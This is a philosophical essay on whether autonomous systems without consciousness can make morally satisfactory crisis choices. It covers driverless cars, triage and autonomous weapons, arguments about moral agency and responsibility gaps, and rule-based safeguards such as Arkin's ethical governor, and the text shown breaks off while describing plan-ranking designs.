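# Machine ethics in crises: can autonomous systems without consciousness guarantee morally satisfactory choices?

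## A machine that must choose in a crisis, and what a guarantee would promise

Machine ethics is a field between computer science and moral philosophy. Its researchers ask how to build machines that treat people in morally acceptable ways when no human is in control, and what "acceptable" ought to mean for a machine. The field is small. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues searched the literature for ethical machines that someone had built, or described in enough detail to build, and found 48.

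A crisis choice, the hardest case for machine ethics, is one made under severe time pressure and uncertain perception, with serious harm at stake and sometimes no harmless option. People have always faced such choices, and now autonomous systems, meaning machines that select and carry out actions without a human approving each one, face them too.

In the mildest cases, a machine only warns people. Aircraft carry devices that alert the crew to rising ground or to another plane on a collision course, but the pilot still does the flying. A driverless car must act on its own. Czyszczoń (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent*, points out that its software must choose a response to an imminent collision within milliseconds, which may be far too little time to compute the least harmful one, so the car falls back on shortcuts. A rescue robot in a collapsed building might have to dig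 towards one trapped person at the risk of burying another.

Autonomous weapons belong on the list as well. The official US definition, as reported by the campaign group Human Rights Watch (2023), covers weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets with no further intervention by their operator. An older version of the Department of Defense directive behind that definition let human-supervised weapons do this to defend crewed bases and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks", provided they did not select humans as targets. Such attacks force a crisis choice because there are too many incoming missiles and too little time. The Israeli Harpy drone could already find and destroy enemy radars by itself in the early 1990s, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance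 Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that in October 2026 the US Army was ordered to speed autonomous artillery and combat vehicles into service by fiscal year 2028.

Triage, or deciding which victims get help first, is slower but involves the same kind of choice. After Hurricane Katrina hit New Orleans in 2005, the human relief effort failed badly at tracking needs and moving supplies. The philosopher James Moor conjectured that a machine might one day do that job more competently and more fairly, but he had no trial to support this.

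### Four kinds of ethical agent

The question assumes that none of these machines is conscious. Moor's classification, which most writers in the field still use, helps describe what they might have instead. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, Moor starts with the ethical impact agent, any machine whose operation does good or harm, such as a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually as safety features. For example, a cash machine checks the balance and pays out the right sum. An explicit ethical agent represents ethical considerations and uses them to choose, including when principles conflict. A full ethical agent does all this and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (mental states that are about something). Moor's main example is a normal adult human.

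In *Artificial Moral Agents*, Misselhorn (2022) compares an explicit ethical agent to a chess program. The program represents the position on the board, works out which moves the rules allow, and calculates which is most promising. An explicit ethical agent would go through the same steps with morally relevant facts instead of chess pieces. None of these steps requires awareness, though philosophers dispute whether the results count as ethics.

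The border between implicit and explicit agents is blurred, and Moor conceded in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007) that the difference may sometimes be one of degree. Two medical machines described in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (Cave, Nyrup and colleagues, 2018) show roughly where the border lies. One watches patients by camera, estimates their blood sugar and offers insulin once the estimate reaches a fixed threshold. Its hard problem is the factual one of estimating blood sugar, and the ethical part is a single line of code. The other has an ethical problem to solve, because it must learn from examples when the duty to protect a patient's health should outweigh the duty to respect the patient's refusal of medicine.

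A machine's ability to act independently is separate from its sensitivity to ethics. Misselhorn notes that an autopilot acts largely by itself but has little or no ethical sensitivity, while MedEthEx, a program for teaching medical ethics, handles moral distinctions but doesn't act on them.

Czyszczoń places most current systems, including driverless cars, among the implicit agents, because their good behaviour comes from safety constraints rather than from weighing values. His argument is conceptual and he inspected no vehicle's software, so the classification rests on reasoning alone. If he is right, much of what people ask about "the car's ethics" is really about its designers' foresight. Moor thought that settling for implicit agents was "to be content with too little". Cave and colleagues are less demanding. They treat ethical reasoning as one possible means to acceptable behaviour,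 which leaves room for a machine that behaves perfectly well without it. That seems plausible for a cash machine, but less obviously so for a machine in a crisis, where circumstances may combine in a way that no designer thought of.

An explicit agent needs an ethical theory to apply, and most builders have drawn on one of two families. Rule-based (deontological) ethics judges an act by whether it fits certain rules or duties. Consequence-based ethics (consequentialism) judges it by how well things turn out for everyone it affects. Tolmeijer and colleagues illustrate the difference with a woman on the subway who steps in when teenagers harass an elderly man. She did right on the rule-based view because people have a duty to help those in distress, and on the consequence-based view because the pain she spared him outweighed the teenagers' fun. Both kinds of ethics are hard to program. Rules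 conflict, and every exception makes a rule longer. Consequences are hard to foresee and harder to measure on one scale, and adding them up takes computing time that a crisis may not allow. Builders disagree about which kind is easier. Tolmeijer and colleagues remark that rules look well suited to programming at first glance, whereas a robot builder writing in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* found consequence-based ethics practicable and could hardly see how to start on rule-based ethics.

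### A car and a fallen cyclist

An invented case illustrates the differences. A driverless car with one occupant is travelling at 50 km/h down a two-way street. A cyclist falls in its lane, too close for braking alone to remove the danger. Another car is approaching in the opposite lane, and a pedestrian is walking on the pavement. The driverless car has three options, and the figures below show each person's probability of serious injury under each one.

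| Option | Cyclist | Occupant | Oncoming driver | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: brake in lane | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| B: swerve into the oncoming lane | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
| C: mount the pavement | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.25 |

The figures are made up, and they make the engineer's task easier than it would be in practice. No real car could estimate them to two decimal places, and a real sensor might mistake the cyclist for a bin bag. The case is also simpler than the ones philosophers tend to prefer. Misselhorn's driverless car must hit either four elderly people and a dog or a woman with two children, and she then asks whether it matters who crossed against the red light. Here, age is not a factor and nobody has done wrong. Each option still shifts danger from one person to another, and options B and C endanger people whom the car could have left alone.

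### What "satisfactory" and "guarantee" can mean

Suppose the car picks one of the three. People who ask whether that choice was morally satisfactory may have quite different standards in mind.

They may mean that the choice was permissible, meaning that it broke no binding moral requirement. Several options can pass this test, or none can, in which case the car faces a moral dilemma in the strict sense. They may mean that the choice was the best available, in that no other option was morally better. Applying this standard requires ranking the options, which in turn requires a view about how to compare a cyclist's risk with a pedestrian's. Or they may mean that the choice was at least as good as one a competent, attentive human driver would make in the same seat with the same second to act.

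A choice can easily meet one of these standards without meeting the others. A competent driver might well brake in a straight line out of reflex, which would meet the human standard by definition but leave the cyclist at eight times the risk of either swerve. The driver's competence does not determine whether braking was also permissible, or best.

All three standards appear in the literature, though writers seldom distinguish them. Cave and colleagues combine two of them when they define an ethically aligned machine as one that functions in a way that is ethically desirable "or at least ethically acceptable". Moor observes that computers often find acceptable answers where no procedure exists for finding the best one. But his test of a robot's competence is whether it justifies its decisions as well as good human decision-makers justify theirs. He prefers this to simply comparing choices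 because humans disagree so much about ethics. In a crisis, however, the justification comes after the crash, when it can help investigators judge the machine but is too late to protect the cyclist.

Moor also cautions that, whatever the standard, someone might reasonably want to decide for herself what to eat tonight even if a robot is perfectly competent to decide for her. Showing that a machine chooses well is therefore a large part of the case for letting it choose, but not all of it.

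"Guarantee" is equally ambiguous. A logical guarantee means that the machine never fails in the cases the guarantee covers. A probabilistic guarantee means that its failure rate is no higher than some number ε. A comparative guarantee means only that its failure rate is lower than *h*, the rate for a stated human standard. Once somebody has measured *h*, the comparative guarantee becomes a probabilistic one with *h* as the ceiling. Until then, it is hard to know what failure rate the comparative guarantee allows.

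Different evidence supports each of these guarantees. Tolmeijer and colleagues sort builders' evaluations of ethical machines into proofs, tests and informal checks, such as a few example scenarios. Proofs are the natural way to support a logical guarantee, but they cover only the mathematical model of the car and the street. Enough tests can support the other two guarantees. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a machine fails in at most one in 10,000 crisis choices, testers need about 30,000 independent, representative trials without a failure. A few example scenarios can't support any guarantee, even if the machine behaves sensibly in all of them.

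"Satisfactory" grades a single choice and "guarantee" describes a whole run of choices, so any sense of the one can go with any sense of the other. That makes nine questions out of what looked like one, and they do not have the same answer:

| Each choice is to be… | Logical guarantee | Probabilistic guarantee | Comparative guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| permissible | Possible for precise rules inside a model; impossible where every option breaks a requirement | Possible, if testers can count breaches | Possible, if testers can count human breaches too |
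| the best available | Only if the harm estimates are true and people agree how to weigh them | Only relative to an agreed measure of harm | Needs the same agreement, but the machine may miss the best option as long as people miss it more often |
| as good as a competent human would achieve | Doubtful outside narrow tasks, since one case where the human does better refutes it | Possible, given good records of what competent humans do | Possible, and open to direct test: does the machine reach that level more often than ordinary drivers do? |

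Much of the argument about machines in crises arises because people have different cells of this table in mind. An engineer who has proved that a car never enters the oncoming lane has a logical guarantee that the car keeps one rule. A critic who replies that the car may still hit the cyclist is asking for the best available choice, so both can be right.

### Where the human stands

People often propose human control as the remedy when a guarantee no longer holds, so the usual terms for it also need defining. With a human in the loop, the machine may not act until a human approves or answers. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a human watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, it acts with no human input.

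Whether a human is "in the loop" or "on the loop" depends partly on what the loop includes. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) gives the example of adaptive cruise control that brakes by itself when the car ahead slows down. If the loop covers all of driving, including the decision to switch the system on, the driver is in it. If it covers only speed and following distance, the driver is on it. The answer can also depend on policy as well as engineering. Just Security describes the Altius, a military drone that can carry out an entire mission under supervision, which would put its operator on the loop. But according to its manufacturer's chief executive in 2023, the operator had to make the final call on each target, so policy put a human in the loop.

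DiNapoli concludes that the US military should give up the vocabulary of the loop. A less drastic fix is to apply the term only to the single crisis choice and ask where the human is at that moment. A human in the loop would have to understand the scene and answer before the car acted, and at 50 km/h the car gets about 14 metres closer to the cyclist every second. A human on the loop would have to notice a swerve, judge it to be wrong and override it before it was over. Only the engineers who tuned the software months earlier had time to think, and they are outside the loop. One of DiNapoli's objections is that talk of the loop draws attention away from such earlier human decisions.

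## What a chooser without consciousness lacks

The driverless car in the cyclist example feels nothing while it chooses. Several philosophers think this alone disqualifies it, however good its choices are. They mostly write about weapons that might choose to kill, but many of their arguments would also apply to a car that has to decide whom to endanger.

Consciousness here means phenomenal consciousness, which a being has if there is something it is like for it to be in pain or to see red. *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) distinguishes this from access consciousness, which only requires that information be available for reasoning and memory. A car may have something like access consciousness, since it uses its estimate of the cyclist's position to brake and steer, but it has no feelings about the cyclist.

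### Can anyone write moral judgement down?

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made two much-discussed arguments in a 2015 paper on autonomous weapons. They wanted objections that better sensors and software could never remove. Danaher (2015), in *Should we stop killer robots?*, sets out one of them roughly like this:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, meaning that someone could reduce it to an exhaustive list of principles.
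2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. So a machine cannot exercise moral judgement.

Most of the argument is meant to show that moral judgement can't be codified. The philosopher John McDowell held that however subtle a moral code is, applying it mechanically will seem wrong in some cases. Jonathan Dancy goes further and denies that moral judgement involves general principles at all. Even philosophers who favour principles often say that people need judgement to apply them. If so, a programmer can't build judgement out of principles.

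Purves and his co-authors take no view on what judgement requires. It might be consciousness, practical wisdom, or the ability to adjust one's principles and intuitions until they fit together. They think a programmed computer could not have any of these.

The weak point is the claim that a machine needs a written list. Danaher objects that a machine can infer its own principles from a large set of sample cases, so nobody has to spell them out. Learning from examples has since become the normal way to build AI, so the claim looks less plausible now than it did in 2015. Semler adds that if the problem is codifying morality, it lies in how people program machines and has nothing to do with consciousness.

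Véliz (2021) raises a related worry that this reply doesn't answer. In *Moral zombies*, a programmer who wants a machine to avoid causing suffering tells it not to make people cry. The rule would then forbid vaccinating a child. The programmer can add an exception for vaccinations, but the machine is still following a stand-in for morality, which may fail in the next unfamiliar situation. A machine that learns from examples could have the same problem. This worry is a prediction about error rates, though. It's a good reason to doubt a logical guarantee that every choice will be permissible, but it doesn't establish whether the machine will go wrong more often than people, who also meet situations that nothing has prepared them for.

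### Acting for the right reasons

Suppose the machine does make fewer mistakes. Purves and his co-authors concede that it might be better at finding the facts (is that a soldier or a farmer?) and at carrying out a decision on time. Their second argument is that even a machine which always did what morality required would not do it for moral reasons:

1. Just war theory, the traditional set of principles about when and how people may fight, requires those who kill in war to act for the right reasons.
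2. Acting for a reason takes certain mental states, such as beliefs and desires, or at least the attitude of taking some fact to count in favour of an action.
3. Machines do not have these states.
4. So there is something wrong with sending a machine to kill, even if it picks only legitimate targets.

To support the requirement, they imagine a sociopathic soldier who kills only the people he is allowed to kill but is never moved by moral considerations. Most of us would be uneasy about sending him into battle, and more uneasy about a government that deliberately recruited an army of such men. They think deploying autonomous weapons is like adopting that recruitment policy.

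Danaher uses a numerical example to show the harm this unease might cause. A soldier with sound moral judgement is slow and misreads the scene, so he picks a morally inappropriate target 20 per cent of the time. A machine with no moral judgement does so 5 per cent of the time. Over a hundred attacks, preferring the soldier means 15 more inappropriate targets. It's hard to see how the soldier's better reasons could justify that to the people he hits. Purves and his co-authors can partly accept this, because they don't want an absolute ban. They claim only that there is always a reason against using such weapons, which a large enough reduction in mistakes could outweigh.

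Young (2022), in *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?*, challenges the comparison with soldiers. Judged on reasons alone, only an idealised army would be better than an autonomous weapon. Real soldiers are likely to act for the right reasons, but not certain to. A weapon that can't act for the right reason can't act for the wrong one either, and Young thinks this makes it morally preferable to regular troops.

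The claim that machines lack the necessary mental states is also open to doubt. Semler points out that most theories of belief define it by what it does rather than how it feels, and that a popular theory treats desire the same way. On those theories, a machine could believe that helping a stranger is right, want to do what is right, and therefore help the stranger for a moral reason. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) observes that the military robots of the near future will inherit their goals from us. If so, a less ambitious reply is that we should perhaps look for the right reasons in the people who set those goals. That seems natural for the car, which steers around cyclists because its designers wanted it to.

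### Moral zombies

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature physically identical to a person but with no experiences. Véliz invents a moral counterpart. Her moral zombie gives to charity, betrays its friends and threatens people just as we do, but it never feels compassion or guilt. She argues that it would not be a moral agent, and that algorithms are partial moral zombies already at work among us. Her argument comes to this:

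1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons and to answer for what it does.
2. Both of these take an understanding of what it is to harm or benefit someone.
3. Only a being that has felt pain and pleasure can have that understanding.
4. Algorithms feel nothing.
5. So algorithms are not moral agents.

One of Véliz's examples is a robot that offers to carry a woman's heavy shopping. Véliz says the robot is following an instruction, and the woman's struggle is not a reason for it to help, because it has no wish to relieve her and no idea what aching arms feel like. She concludes that Moor's explicit ethical agents and full ethical agents are the same category. If she is right, a machine that uses ethical considerations to choose, without being conscious, is a tool with a list of weighted items that its makers call values, rather than a lesser kind of ethical agent.

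The argument depends on the claim that understanding harm takes experience of it. Véliz thinks some acquaintance with pain is necessary, though not experience of every harm, since someone who has never given birth can still sympathise with a woman in labour. Semler challenges this requirement. A person who has only been ordinarily sad doesn't know what depression is like, yet she can understand why it matters morally. We know that it's wrong to hurt an octopus without having any idea how an octopus feels. The understanding here seems to come from knowing facts about harm, which a machine could know too. Semler also goes through the abilities that make up moral understanding on one standard account, such as following an explanation of why an act is wrong, giving one in your own words, and drawing the right conclusion in a similar case. None of these abilities obviously requires feeling anything.

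Some evidence supports Véliz. Psychopaths can be highly intelligent and can report what other people consider wrong, but they seem unable to appreciate it, and their callousness appears to correlate with their tolerance of pain. Semler replies that psychopaths also have wide-ranging deficits in rational self-control, which might explain their behaviour just as well. Another possibility is that they are simply bad moral agents.

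Semler admits that everyone in her examples has felt something at some time, and that nothing yet has moral understanding without consciousness. So she claims only to have shifted the burden of proof. That seems fair, since Véliz would need to explain how having once felt a minor pain, such as a stubbed toe, helps anyone understand why it is wrong to make someone a refugee.

Luciano Floridi and J.W. Sanders, whose 2004 paper Véliz disputes, set weaker conditions for moral agency that don't require consciousness, a view they call "mind-less morality". For them, an agent is morally accountable for an action if it is the source of that action and the action causes moral good or evil. To be morally responsible, it also needs the right intentional states. A machine could therefore count as a moral agent without being open to blame. Véliz answers that identifying a moral agent already means identifying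 someone we can praise or blame. Some of this disagreement is about words, since both sides could accept that the car is the source of the cyclist's injury and that it makes no sense to resent the car.

Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, takes a different route to the conclusion that consciousness is unnecessary. People competently judge whether others are moral agents without first establishing that they are conscious, so consciousness can't be part of what they are judging. An obvious objection is that we do know other humans are conscious, and Gudmunsen therefore restricts the argument to non-humans. Another objection is that a concept can have conditions which are very hard to check, and this one seems harder to shake off. (Whether a man is a murderer depends on his intentions, even if no one ever finds out what they were.)

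But Gudmunsen doesn't think today's machines are moral agents. A moral agent must both respond to moral reasons and be autonomous, and artificial systems normally don't do both at once. A machine that takes its moral views from people defers to them, and a machine that people designed is generally not responsible for what it does. Gudmunsen suggests that artificial agents might have to evolve to become moral agents. The dispute about consciousness therefore matters less for the present car, because Véliz and Gudmunsen both deny that it is a moral agent.

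### A dilemma belongs to somebody

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita to argue that machine ethics rests on a misunderstanding of ethics. In his example, Adam's father is in a coma after a car accident. If the doctors do everything they can, the father will probably live another decade in worse health. If they don't, he will probably die and his organs could save three people. Adam enters the details into an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, does what it suggests, and sleeps well that night. Sparrow compares him with Brian, who uses an app to calculate the interest on a mortgage, and Charles, who lets an engineer decide how to repair his car. Brian and Charles seem sensible, but Adam seems shallow, even if the app gives exactly the same advice as a panel of experts would.

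Sparrow's explanation is that anyone could solve Brian's problem for him, because a sum is the same sum whoever does it. Adam's dilemma is Adam's. If he later comes to regret the decision, it will be no comfort that he followed the best advice available. The argument against moral machines then runs:

1. A moral dilemma is a dilemma for a particular person, who cannot hand over responsibility for resolving it.
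2. A decision can belong to a chooser in this way only if it makes sense to think of the chooser as feeling remorse.
3. This makes no sense for a machine, which has no life that guilt could blight, and no face or body in which others could tell real remorse from fake.
4. So machines do not make ethical decisions. The people who design and use them do.

For similar reasons, Sparrow thinks that nobody can teach a machine ethics from a collection of ethical judgements. The weight of moral advice depends on who gives it, so the same sentence can be profound from someone who has lived through the problem and banal on a tea towel. For the teaching approach, he cites Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, among others. Their work includes having a machine learn principles for handling conflicting duties from a dialogue with ethicists.

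A defender of the Andersons could reply that the machine's choices need only match those that careful ethicists would make. Whether the machine owns the dilemma would then not matter. Sparrow allows for this reply, since he grants that a machine's choices can have better or worse consequences and can convey more or less respect for people. His example is also somewhat less persuasive when applied to a crisis. Adam looks shallow partly because he had time to think and didn't use it. A driver who will reach the cyclist in one second has no time to deliberate, although she, unlike the car, may feel remorse for years afterwards.

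### Being killed by a machine

Even people who accept that a soldier is a legitimate target often feel that a machine should not be the one to kill him. The dignity argument tries to say why:

1. Anyone who kills an enemy, even permissibly, must respect him as a human being.
2. Respecting him takes some grasp of what he is and what his death means.
3. A machine has no such grasp.
4. So a machine that kills him wrongs him, even if a human could have killed him without wronging him.

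Sparrow defends a version of this argument in *Robots and respect*, based on the moral foundations of the principle of distinction, which allows attacks on combatants but not on civilians. But he concedes that the strongest form of the argument works only if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is merely the means by which a commander kills, the argument relies on convention about what respect requires, and conventions can change.

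This concession makes the dignity argument awkward to combine with Véliz's argument or with Sparrow's own later one. If the machine is only a tool, the commander does the killing, and she can grasp what she is doing. It is difficult to maintain that a machine with too little agency to make a moral decision has enough to insult its victim.

Another, blunter reply is that the victim's injury is the same whatever the chooser feels. The cyclist's broken leg hurts just as much if a horrified human was driving. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, acknowledge that critics have had trouble explaining why it should matter much whether a human or a machine kills a combatant. They also ask whether the usual worries about autonomous weapons differ from those about long-distance weapons that humans guide. A person who dies in a missile strike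 has no contact with the operator, who may have been thinking about something else.

The reply doesn't refute the dignity argument, because people can suffer wrongs that do them no further physical harm, such as an insult at a funeral. But defenders of the argument then have to identify a wrong beyond the injury, and the most promising candidate depends on treating the weapon as the killer. The argument is even weaker for the car, because nobody has targeted the cyclist and the car's designers presumably want her to live.

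### What a machine gains by feeling nothing

The roboticist Ronald Arkin treats the lack of feeling as an advantage. In his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, he argued that robots might obey the laws of war more consistently than soldiers. As Schieman explains, Arkin asks only that robots do better than soldiers, who frequently break those laws. Robots don't get frightened, angry or tired. They also have no life to protect, so a robot could wait to confirm a target when a frightened soldier would shoot.

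A robot's lack of a life to protect also benefits the side that sends it. Strawser, one of the three critics of autonomous weapons above, had earlier defended remotely piloted drones with what he called the principle of unnecessary risk. As Blog of the APA summarises it, drones are justified in a just war because, like spears and tanks, they take soldiers further out of harm's way. The principle seems to favour autonomous weapons too, but it concerns the safety of one's own soldiers and leaves open how well the weapon treats everyone else.

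Arkin's main evidence about soldiers is a study by the US Army's Office of the Surgeon General, conducted during the Iraq War and published in 2006. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* uses the word "staggering" for the number of war crimes that US troops admitted to, the number they saw but did not report, and their self-reported ignorance of what a war crime is. Self-reports are imperfect, but soldiers have little reason to invent crimes of their own, so the real figures could well be higher.

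This evidence supports half of Arkin's comparison. It shows that the human failure rate, *h*, is well above zero in a real war, which anyone who objects that robots would make terrible mistakes has to take into account. But the survey involved no robots, so it doesn't show that their failure rate would be lower. Arkin also sets the standard at the average soldier. A robot could meet that standard and still do worse than a competent soldier, who knows the law and stays calm.

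Semler thinks that moral agency is possible without feelings, but allows that people without them might struggle to notice that a situation was morally serious, or to act quickly enough to make a difference. She thinks that reason and rules of thumb from past experience could fill the gap in a machine, but engineers would have to demonstrate this. Feelings can also make people refuse to act. Véliz remarks that a killer robot can't become a pacifist after considering the consequences of its actions. A soldier may be too horrified to obey a monstrous order, but a robot will obey it unless somebody has anticipated such orders and built in a safeguard. Arkin's ethical governor, a software layer that blocks proposed actions that break its rules, is meant to be such a safeguard.

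The balance of benefits and drawbacks looks better for the self-driving car. Tiredness and distraction cause many crashes, and drivers seldom need to be capable of moral horror to avoid a cyclist. But the car must first recognise the cyclist as a person, and a human driver's alarm at seeing someone fall may be quicker and more reliable than some software.

### The responsibility gap

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asked who would be to blame if an autonomous weapon committed what would normally be a war crime. The programmers could say they never claimed to be able to predict everything the machine would do. The commander could say she didn't choose the target and couldn't have controlled the choice. The machine did choose the target, but we can't meaningfully punish it. If it's unfair to blame any of them, there is a responsibility gap, meaning a harm caused by a machine for which no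 human seems fairly answerable. Since a just war requires that someone be answerable for wrongful deaths, Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

Some philosophers deny that the gap exists. George Lucas, quoted in Blog of the APA, held that morality and legality are the responsibility of the whole system, including its people, and not just of its machine components. On this view a robot can malfunction but can't commit a war crime. MacIntosh (2017) argues that sending out a robot is much like sending a soldier into battle, a police officer on patrol or a lawyer into a trial. In each case we deputise an agent we don't then directly control, and we have long used morality and law to regulate that. The comparison is helpful for the people who deputise, but a police officer who shoots the wrong person can, unlike a robot, stand trial himself, so his superiors don't have to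 carry all of the blame.

Véliz puts the responsibility on the people who design, program, commission, implement and supervise the machine. Sparrow comes close to this in his 2021 paper, where he writes that if a machine meets an ethical question its designers or users couldn't anticipate, one or both of them will become responsible for whatever it does. This seems hard to reconcile with his earlier argument that it would be unfair to blame them, unless he means that people who release a machine they can't predict have accepted the blame in advance. He adds that this may be a strong reason not to use the machine when the stakes are high enough.

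The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* proposes making the robot itself a suitable target for blame. It argues that military robots will sometimes err, so it would be useful to build them to recognise human expressions of blame and respond appropriately. Véliz would call this theatre, because locking up a robot that values nothing does not punish it. Both could be right, since blame might improve the robot's later choices without satisfying a victim's family that someone has answered for the harm.

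Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, call Sparrow's argument the most important one against killer robots and accept its framework, just war theory. But they deny that responsibility is the crucial moral question, and they argue, without appealing to the total number of lives saved, that using such robots can be permissible. Purves and his co-authors noticed a corresponding "merit gap": if a robot behaves admirably, there may be nobody to praise. Few people worry about that. Perhaps the responsibility gap is less about the logic of agency than about our need to have someone answer for a death.

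Most of this need is easier to meet in the cyclist example than on a battlefield. If the car swerves and injures the oncoming driver, the manufacturer can pay compensation even if no engineer was careless. But there may be no person the injured driver can fairly blame.

### The outcome and the chooser

In *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, Semler (2025) also asks what would follow if her side of the argument won completely. She supposes that developers have built machines that reason competently about morality and act from moral considerations, but feel nothing. She then considers Indifference, her name for the principle that there would never be a reason to prefer a conscious moral agent as the decision-maker. The principle seems plausible at first, because we have no reason to prefer one of two equally competent human doctors, and preferring a human to an equally competent machine looks like prejudice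 in favour of our own species.

Semler still rejects Indifference because she thinks some decisions call for more than moral agency. Conscious agents can be wronged and can feel emotions, and she thinks these differences matter when a decision involves a relationship or certain forms of responsibility. She doesn't think the human would decide better or have more right to decide. You might want the person who decides about your mother's treatment to be able to care about her, even if a machine would reach the same decision.

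A lack of consciousness can matter in two ways. First, it may change which choices the machine makes. The doubts about codifiability and stand-ins concern this possibility, as do Arkin's claims about fear and anger, and trials and accident records can settle them, at least in principle. Second, it may affect the machine's standing to choose at all, which is the subject of the arguments about right reasons, remorse and dignity. Better accident figures can outweigh these objections but can't show that they are mistaken. Responsibility involves both issues, because designers who can shift the blame onto a machine may become careless, as Véliz warns, and then more people will get hurt.

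This also affects what counts as morally satisfactory. Whether a choice matches what a competent human would achieve depends on its outcome, and on most views so does whether it is the best available. Whether it is permissible may also depend on who or what makes it. If morality requires that only a being who can grasp what death means may choose to kill, then every autonomous weapon violates that requirement each time it selects a person to attack, and no engineering can change that. Such a requirement has some appeal when a state is deciding how to kill its enemies, but much less when a cyclist has fallen in the road and only the car can react quickly enough to help her.

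## Rules that forbid options

If a choice only has to be permissible, engineers can secure that fairly directly. They can put a layer of software between the program that proposes actions and the brakes, steering or weapons that carry them out, and have that layer block any action that breaks a rule. The rest of the machine can then be simple or sophisticated.

A rule layer works in four steps:

1. The planning software proposes several candidate actions.
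2. Another program describes each candidate in the terms that the rules use, such as "enters the oncoming lane" or "damages property".
3. The rule layer removes every candidate whose description breaks a rule.
4. The remaining candidates pass to the part of the machine that picks one and acts.

### The cyclist under a rule

Suppose the driverless car's only rule is never to put anyone in serious danger who isn't already in danger. To apply it, the car needs a list of the people already in danger and a cut-off for "serious". Let the list contain the cyclist and the car's occupant, and let any chance of serious injury above 0.01 count as serious danger.

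| Option | People newly in serious danger | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A: brake in lane | nobody | passes |
| B: swerve into the oncoming lane | oncoming driver (0.15) | removed |
| C: mount the pavement | pedestrian (0.25) | removed |

So the car brakes in its lane without having to add up anyone's injuries, and an investigator could check the decision by hand afterwards. The rule also has some moral appeal, since the pedestrian had nothing to do with the cyclist's fall and it seems unfair to harm her because of it.

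But the rule takes no account of how much risk the cyclist faces. Her chance of serious injury under A is 0.40, but the car would still choose A if that chance were 0.99 and mounting the pavement gave the pedestrian only a 0.02 chance of injury. Raising the cut-off to 0.05 would permit that swerve, but then somebody has to decide how much risk a stranger should bear for the cyclist's sake, which is the sort of weighing the rule seemed to avoid.

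What the rule permits also depends on who counts as already in danger. Suppose the oncoming lane is empty, but swerving might send the car into a tree and gives the occupant a 0.15 chance of serious injury. The rule permits the swerve only if the occupant counts as already in danger. People could reasonably disagree about whether he does, because he chose to ride in the car but was safe until it swerved. Carmakers have a commercial interest in the answer. A Mercedes representative, for instance, once announced that the company's driverless cars would put their owners' safety ahead of pedestrians' safety.

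### Arkin's ethical governor

The best-known rule layer is Arkin's ethical governor for armed robots, which checks every lethal action before the robot performs it. Arkin designed it with funding from the US Army and named it after the device that kept James Watt's steam engine within safe limits.

The robot's perception software labels what it detects, for example as a combatant, and attaches a degree of certainty to each label. The governor turns this information into statements that are either true or false, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark". It then compares these with two stores of rules. One holds the laws of war, which nobody can change without special two-key permission. The other holds the rules of engagement for the current mission, which can oblige the robot to attack as well as forbid it. The checks come in this order:

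1. Has the robot identified the target with enough certainty? People set the required level before the mission.
2. Would the attack break any prohibition? If it breaks even one, the governor blocks it.
3. Does at least one rule oblige the robot to attack? If none does, the governor blocks the attack.
4. Which weapon and release point would destroy the target with the least harm to bystanders? If even the least harm is too much, the governor blocks the attack.

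This is stricter than a plain filter because the robot may fire only if something requires it to and nothing prohibits it.

Arkin's team tested a prototype in simulation. In one scene, a drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral inside the kill zone. The team had set the drone's control software to attack any identified enemy, so it orders a strike. The governor blocks the strike because a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. In another scene, an enemy convoy is surrounded by a hospital, a full apartment building and a stationary taxi. The governor rejects every release point from which a bomb would damage either building, and permits one that spares both but might kill the people in the taxi.

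These scenes show that the software follows its design. They give very little evidence of how often it would fail in a war, since the team wrote both scenes and the drone recognised everything in them correctly. The governor is also only partly a system of prohibitions. An absolute rule protects the hospital, but the governor weighs the taxi's occupants against the military value of the convoy.

Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, criticizes that weighing, claiming that no known ethical governor could work out whether an attack is proportionate, meaning that the harm it does is not excessive for what it achieves. Arkin's prototype uses a table instead. Targets have a military importance from 1 to 5, and the table gives the most collateral damage acceptable at each level, from none at level 1 to high at level 5. The team made up these values for the demonstration.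 So Nallur seems to be right about the hard part, which is deciding how many deaths a target such as a convoy justifies. The governor estimates casualties and looks up a limit that people have set.

It isn't clear whether any army has adopted the design. When the science writer Paul Hyman asked about the US Defense Department's plans, Arkin replied that "you never really know".

### Ranking plans by the principles they break

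Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, propose a layer that ranks options instead of just blocking some of them. A "rational agent" makes the decisions. In this field, the term means a program organised around beliefs (stored statements about the world), desires (goals) and intentions (plans it has adopted).

The agent reasons about ethics only in exceptional circumstances. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) explains that the design assumes engineers have already tested or verified the agent's behaviour in normal ones. In exceptional circumstances, a separate planner has to produce new plans, which nobody has checked. The planner lists the ethical principles each plan would affect, and the agent compares the lists.

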